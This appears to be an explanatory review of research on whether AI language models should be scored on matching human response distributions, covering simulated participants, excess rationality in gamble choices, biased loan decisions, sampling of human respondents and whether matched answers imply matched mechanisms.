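If two groups of people differ by 10 points on average and the standard deviation within each group is 20, d is 0.5. A model that reproduces the 10-point difference exactly, but whose simulated people have a standard deviation of only 5 within each group, will produce a d of 2, four times the human value.

The three newer models' average error in d ranged from 1.25 to 3.90, compared with 0.80 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model that the researchers had not adapted to human data. The newer models' response distributions were also further from people's. In one study, each newer model gave the same answer for every simulated participant within each of the two groups being compared. Comparing only the averages would have hidden this uniformity, as would using a single answer key.

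The paper also introduces a competing model, Chiron, which the researchers report was closer to people than all three. Their main finding about the newer models agrees with that of Wu and colleagues, who saw low variation in the answers they sampled from earlier models. The finding concerns models that play one participant at a time. GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 might still do better than their predecessors on CogGym's forecasts, where a model can write down a wide spread of answers without having to produce that spread in its own samples.

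## Whether an AI system should be scored on matching people

How much a model should be penalized for answering differently from people depends on what it is used for. When GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer for every simulated participant in a group, it failed as a stand-in for varied people, but that uniformity would be desirable in a program that checks proofs.

### Sorting tasks by purpose

Ying and colleagues exclude theorem proving, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting from their recommendations. These tasks have a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a system that reproduced people's mistakes would be worse at them.

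Judgments about morality, social behaviour and humour have no such standard. Whoever wrote the answer key for the self-driving car question had no fact to base it on, and Ying and colleagues call scoring against a fixed label in these areas "fundamentally misguided". Even so, a model should not necessarily answer as the population does. A test can show whether a model knows how opinion is divided, but survey data can't settle whether the model should give moral advice in the same proportions.

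Systems that simulate people or work with them are a different case, because they must also predict human error. A driving system, for example, will hit some pedestrians if it expects them all to look before they cross.

The same question can serve more than one of these purposes. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of gambles from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, people receive $1,000, then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. Most take the sure $500. In the second, people receive $2,000, then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most take the gamble. The two choices are identical, because in both the sure option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000.

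Bini and colleagues class each model answer as rational, human-like or neither. An investor looking for advice wants the rational answer, while a researcher simulating investors wants the human-like one. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of 11 kinds of bias, uses only tasks with a computable correct answer, so it treats human-like bias as a fault. A benchmark for simulated investors would have to score many of the same answers the opposite way.

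Newer models can be more like people on questions about preferences and more rational on questions about beliefs. Among the older models that Bini and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of six questions about preferences, compared with one for Claude 2. On ten questions about beliefs, which probability theory can answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro got all of them right and Gemini 1.0 Pro got only two.

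### Simulated participants

Researchers and companies want to test experiments and products on simulated people before paying real ones. For this to work, the simulated people have to make the same mistakes as real people.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' predictions of people on 9,831 choices between gambles. The rational benchmark was expected value, which multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with choosing the option with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that benchmark and only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Its predictions for monkeys were closer to the human choices than its predictions for humans were.

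The predictions with reasoning came from a single run per question, so each one had everyone choosing the same gamble. This helps explain why reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices in all four models tested with and without it, but also raised the mean squared error in three of them. The single run doesn't explain the excess rationality, because the pattern was similar when the researchers asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble.

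*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) later tested 20 models and 360 people on the same choices between gambles. The leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with a calculator that always maximises the expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. No leading model had a correlation above 0.42 with people. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which probably brought out human departures from expected value, so 0.14 is not typical of human choices in general. It also measured what models choose themselves, and a model that maximises payoffs might still correctly predict that people don't.

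Models with less training in mathematical reasoning were less rational, but not much more like people. Their choices changed far more than people's when Ge and colleagues reversed the order of the options or presented gains as losses. Excess rationality also doesn't explain every gap between models and people, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more accurate than the participants on the few CogGym experiments that allowed a comparison.

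Games between several players show a similar tendency. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies and finds that models usually play more fairly or cooperatively than people, or closer to equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a public goods game, players decide each round how much to pay into a shared pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that people's contributions fell over the rounds while the models' stayed flat or rose. Changing the models' settings reproduced some of the variety among human players, but not the way people adjust their strategy. A government that tested a voluntary scheme on these models would overestimate how much people would cooperate.

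Simulations can still help find the direction of an effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested models on business decisions such as how much stock to order. The models reproduced the biases that the original experiments had found in people, but their decisions were, on average, closer to the optimum than people's. Measuring the size of a bias would still require human participants.

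When people's answers are nearly right, a model can become more accurate while also matching people more closely. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared how models and people judged the expected payoff of games. Reasoning models' judgments were closer than other models' both to people's judgments and to the payoffs under the best possible play.

### Partners whose behaviour people can predict

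Ying and colleagues also argue that human-like systems would be easier to work with, because people have a lifetime's practice predicting one another. A study described in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives this claim some support. People guessed what a model could do from its answers to other questions, as they would with a person, but the model's strengths didn't follow human patterns. When people gave more weight to wrong answers, simpler models did better than GPT-4, whose good answers had encouraged people to trust it on questions it then got wrong.

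A human pattern of strengths is only one remedy. It would also help if a model reliably warned users when it might be wrong, and people can learn to expect something different from a machine. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which players each choose a number, and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. The more rational a player expects the others to be, the lower the number they should choose. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people.

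A good partner also has to interpret what people do, and the models that Liu, Geng and colleagues tested did so very similarly to people. GPT-4o inferred what someone liked from the items they had chosen, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Like people, it interpreted choices as if they were rational, even though people's choices often aren't. A system could therefore interpret a past choice as a friend would and still mispredict the next one.

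For the same reason, passing as human is a poor test of whether a system is human-like. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues had 1,916 people judge whether answers came from a person or a machine. Judges classed conversations between two people as human 64% of the time, compared with 67% for Blenderbot, an older chatbot, talking to another AI system. The ability to pass as human was almost unrelated to ordinary measures of performance, so it needs its own test. But this ability also helps fraudsters, which is a reason not to treat a high score as an achievement in itself.

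### Prejudice, popular opinion and misplaced doubt

On a benchmark built from loan officers' past decisions, the model that shared the officers' prejudices would score best. Bini and colleagues cite research in which language models did show strong racial bias in mortgage decisions. Telling the models to decide without bias reduced that bias, but it would also lower their scores for matching the officers if the officers were biased too. A researcher studying discrimination may need a model that predicts it, but a bank must not let that model decide who gets a loan. Ying and colleagues also want to keep racial and gender prejudice out of AI systems, though they argue that some other biases help people make decisions.

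Popular opinion can also be wrong without being prejudiced. Suppose 80% of people think a practice is acceptable and 20% think it is wrong. A model that always sides with the majority has a total variation distance of 0.2 from people, and one that always sides with the minority has a distance of 0.8, however good its reasons. A majority-vote key would give the second model no credit. Neither score measures the quality of a moral argument, so researchers who use either one should report the results as agreement with a named group, not as moral competence.

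The objection about doubt applies to questions with known answers. If 40% of the public wrongly believe that two medicines are safe to take together, a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time matches the public perfectly, but a patient needs the right answer every time.

### Reading two scores together

In the first version of their paper, Ying and colleagues suggested that benchmark makers publish the human data alongside a set of "bias-free" labels. In the revision, they drop this suggestion and say there is no clear answer to whether AI systems should reproduce human limitations. The suggestion still deserves consideration because many benchmarks serve several purposes.

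One question from Studdiford and Lupyan is about a painting that is north of Ali when he turns around. The bias-free label is "north". Suppose 60% of people say north and 40% say south. An evaluator asks four hypothetical models many times where the painting is, and separately asks them what share of people would say north.

| Model | Says north | Predicts that people say north | Score against the label | Distance of its answers from people | Distance of its prediction from people |
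|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X | 100% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Model X would make a good guide for walkers, since it can locate the painting and predicts that some people will get it wrong. Y would make a better simulated participant but a bad guide. W gives the right answer but predicts that everyone else will too, much like GPT-4o with the gambles. W and Z are equally far from the human responses, and only the label shows that W is right and Z is usually wrong.

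Averaging the two scores would lose this information. If an evaluator converts the distance of the answers into a similarity (one minus the distance) and averages it with the score against the label, W, X and Y all get 0.8, as does any model that says north between 60% and 100% of the time. The separate question about other people is also essential because, without it, no model could get full marks on both scores. It would have to say north every time for one and only 60% of the time for the other.

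A bias-free label is easy to write for questions about compass directions, though it still needs checking, since checks have exposed many wrong keys elsewhere. Nobody could write one for the self-driving car case without taking a side. Sometimes a partial label is possible. Even if experts disagree about whether a mortgage applicant should get a loan, they can require the same decision for two applicants who differ only in race. A benchmark could publish that requirement next to the human decisions and leave the rest of the question without a key.

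### Whose answers count

Every human distribution describes the particular people who gave the responses. Ge and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 360 participants, all in the United States, and treated them as a single population. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that services like Prolific may introduce their own sampling biases.

How much it matters who answers depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with people who came to the laboratory, who were about as good as online workers at spotting machine-written captions and word associations, and slightly better with conversations. Opinions about family, religion or politics are likely to vary much more with who answers.

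Suppose researchers ask people in two countries whether a woman may refuse to take her elderly father into her home, and the two groups answer very differently.

| Respondents | She may | It depends | She may not | Distance from country 1 | Distance from country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Country 2 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Pooled, half from each | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
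| Pooled, 90% from country 1 | 73% | 10% | 17% | 0.07 | 0.63 |

As with the tied Brexit tweets, a model could match the even pool exactly and still be wrong about both groups. In the last row, the target nearly matches country 1's responses only because the researchers recruited more participants there. A benchmark that recruits wherever online workers are plentiful gives those workers' views more weight without anyone having decided that it should.

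Researchers could instead draw a random sample of the public, or give more weight to answers from groups that are underrepresented online. Weighting corrects each group's share of the sample, but assumes that the members who take online surveys think like those who don't. Even with a perfect sample, researchers would have to choose between counting every person in the world equally, which gives large countries most of the influence, and counting every country equally, which gives a citizen of a small country far more influence than a citizen of a large one.

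A system's intended use can often determine whose responses it should be compared with. Developers of an assistant for patients in Lagos should compare its responses with those of patients in Lagos. For hate speech, a benchmark may need a separate score for how well the system matches the people targeted. A benchmark for general use can publish results by group so that readers can choose the population relevant to them.

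### The same answers from a different process

Cognitive scientists have another reason to want human-like models, because a model that answers as people do might help explain how people think. But matching answers is not enough, as Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment about a table of replies showed. A program that stored the human response shares for every CogGym question would score perfectly, though new questions would reveal that it only looks up answers. Block's table already contains a reply to everything, so no test of answers alone could reveal that it does the same.

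The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information: the problem it solves (computational), the steps it uses (algorithmic) and the hardware it runs on (implementational). A shopkeeper who counts change up from the price and a till that subtracts solve the same problem, but they use different steps, and one runs on neurons and the other on circuits. Ying and colleagues define human-likeness by behaviour, which they place closest to the computational level. A model could therefore meet their definition while working differently from people, as the till does from the shopkeeper.

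Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for such a difference in shopping. They offered 12 models a standard and a premium version of a product, with a context that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. Every model chose the premium version more often as a treat, as people do. One economic theory explains the human effect with a simple formula:

value of a product = a × quality − b × price

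In the theory, thinking of a purchase as a treat raises a, the weight on quality, relative to b, the weight on price. Sun and colleagues varied the prices and descriptions to estimate both weights for ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed more sensitivity to quality and less to price, and 12% showed the reverse of both. If the theory is right about people, the models often made the same choice as people through different changes in the weights, but the researchers didn't give people the same test.

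Training a model on human answers doesn't guarantee that it will reach its answers the way people do, either. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, on a new task in which players gather clues before choosing. Centaur performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models, and didn't use the strategy people use.

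Studdiford and Lupyan take the opposite view of everyday reasoning, arguing that people and models share mechanisms. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, Gemma 4 12B agreed with individual participants about as well as participants agreed with one another. The match is striking, but it is only between answers. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) goes further, using ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. It represents wrong answers as short programs that could have produced them, then tests whether a classifier can tell human errors from machine ones. The classifier succeeds to varying degrees, most easily with the weaker models. The programs suggest how a mistake might have come about, though a different process could have led to the same mistake.

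Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, conclude that a close match to behaviour is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. They ask researchers to state a linking hypothesis, meaning a rule that connects something in the model to something measured in people. One common rule uses surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(token | earlier tokens)

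One rule for comparing a model with people is that people should take longer to read words to which the model assigns a lower probability. A model that fits human data well under one rule may not under another, and larger models don't always predict reading times better. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying several rules and comparing several models. Researchers can then disable parts of a model to test which ones produce the human-like pattern.

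A company that wants to know why customers would refuse a product should care how a model gets its answers, though one that only wants to forecast sales of a product much like its existing ones may not. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used people's stated reasons, such as one respondent's doubt that plant-based ingredients could give enough protection, to predict whether they would buy a product. Real reasons gave the best predictions, while reasons invented by language models often made them worse.
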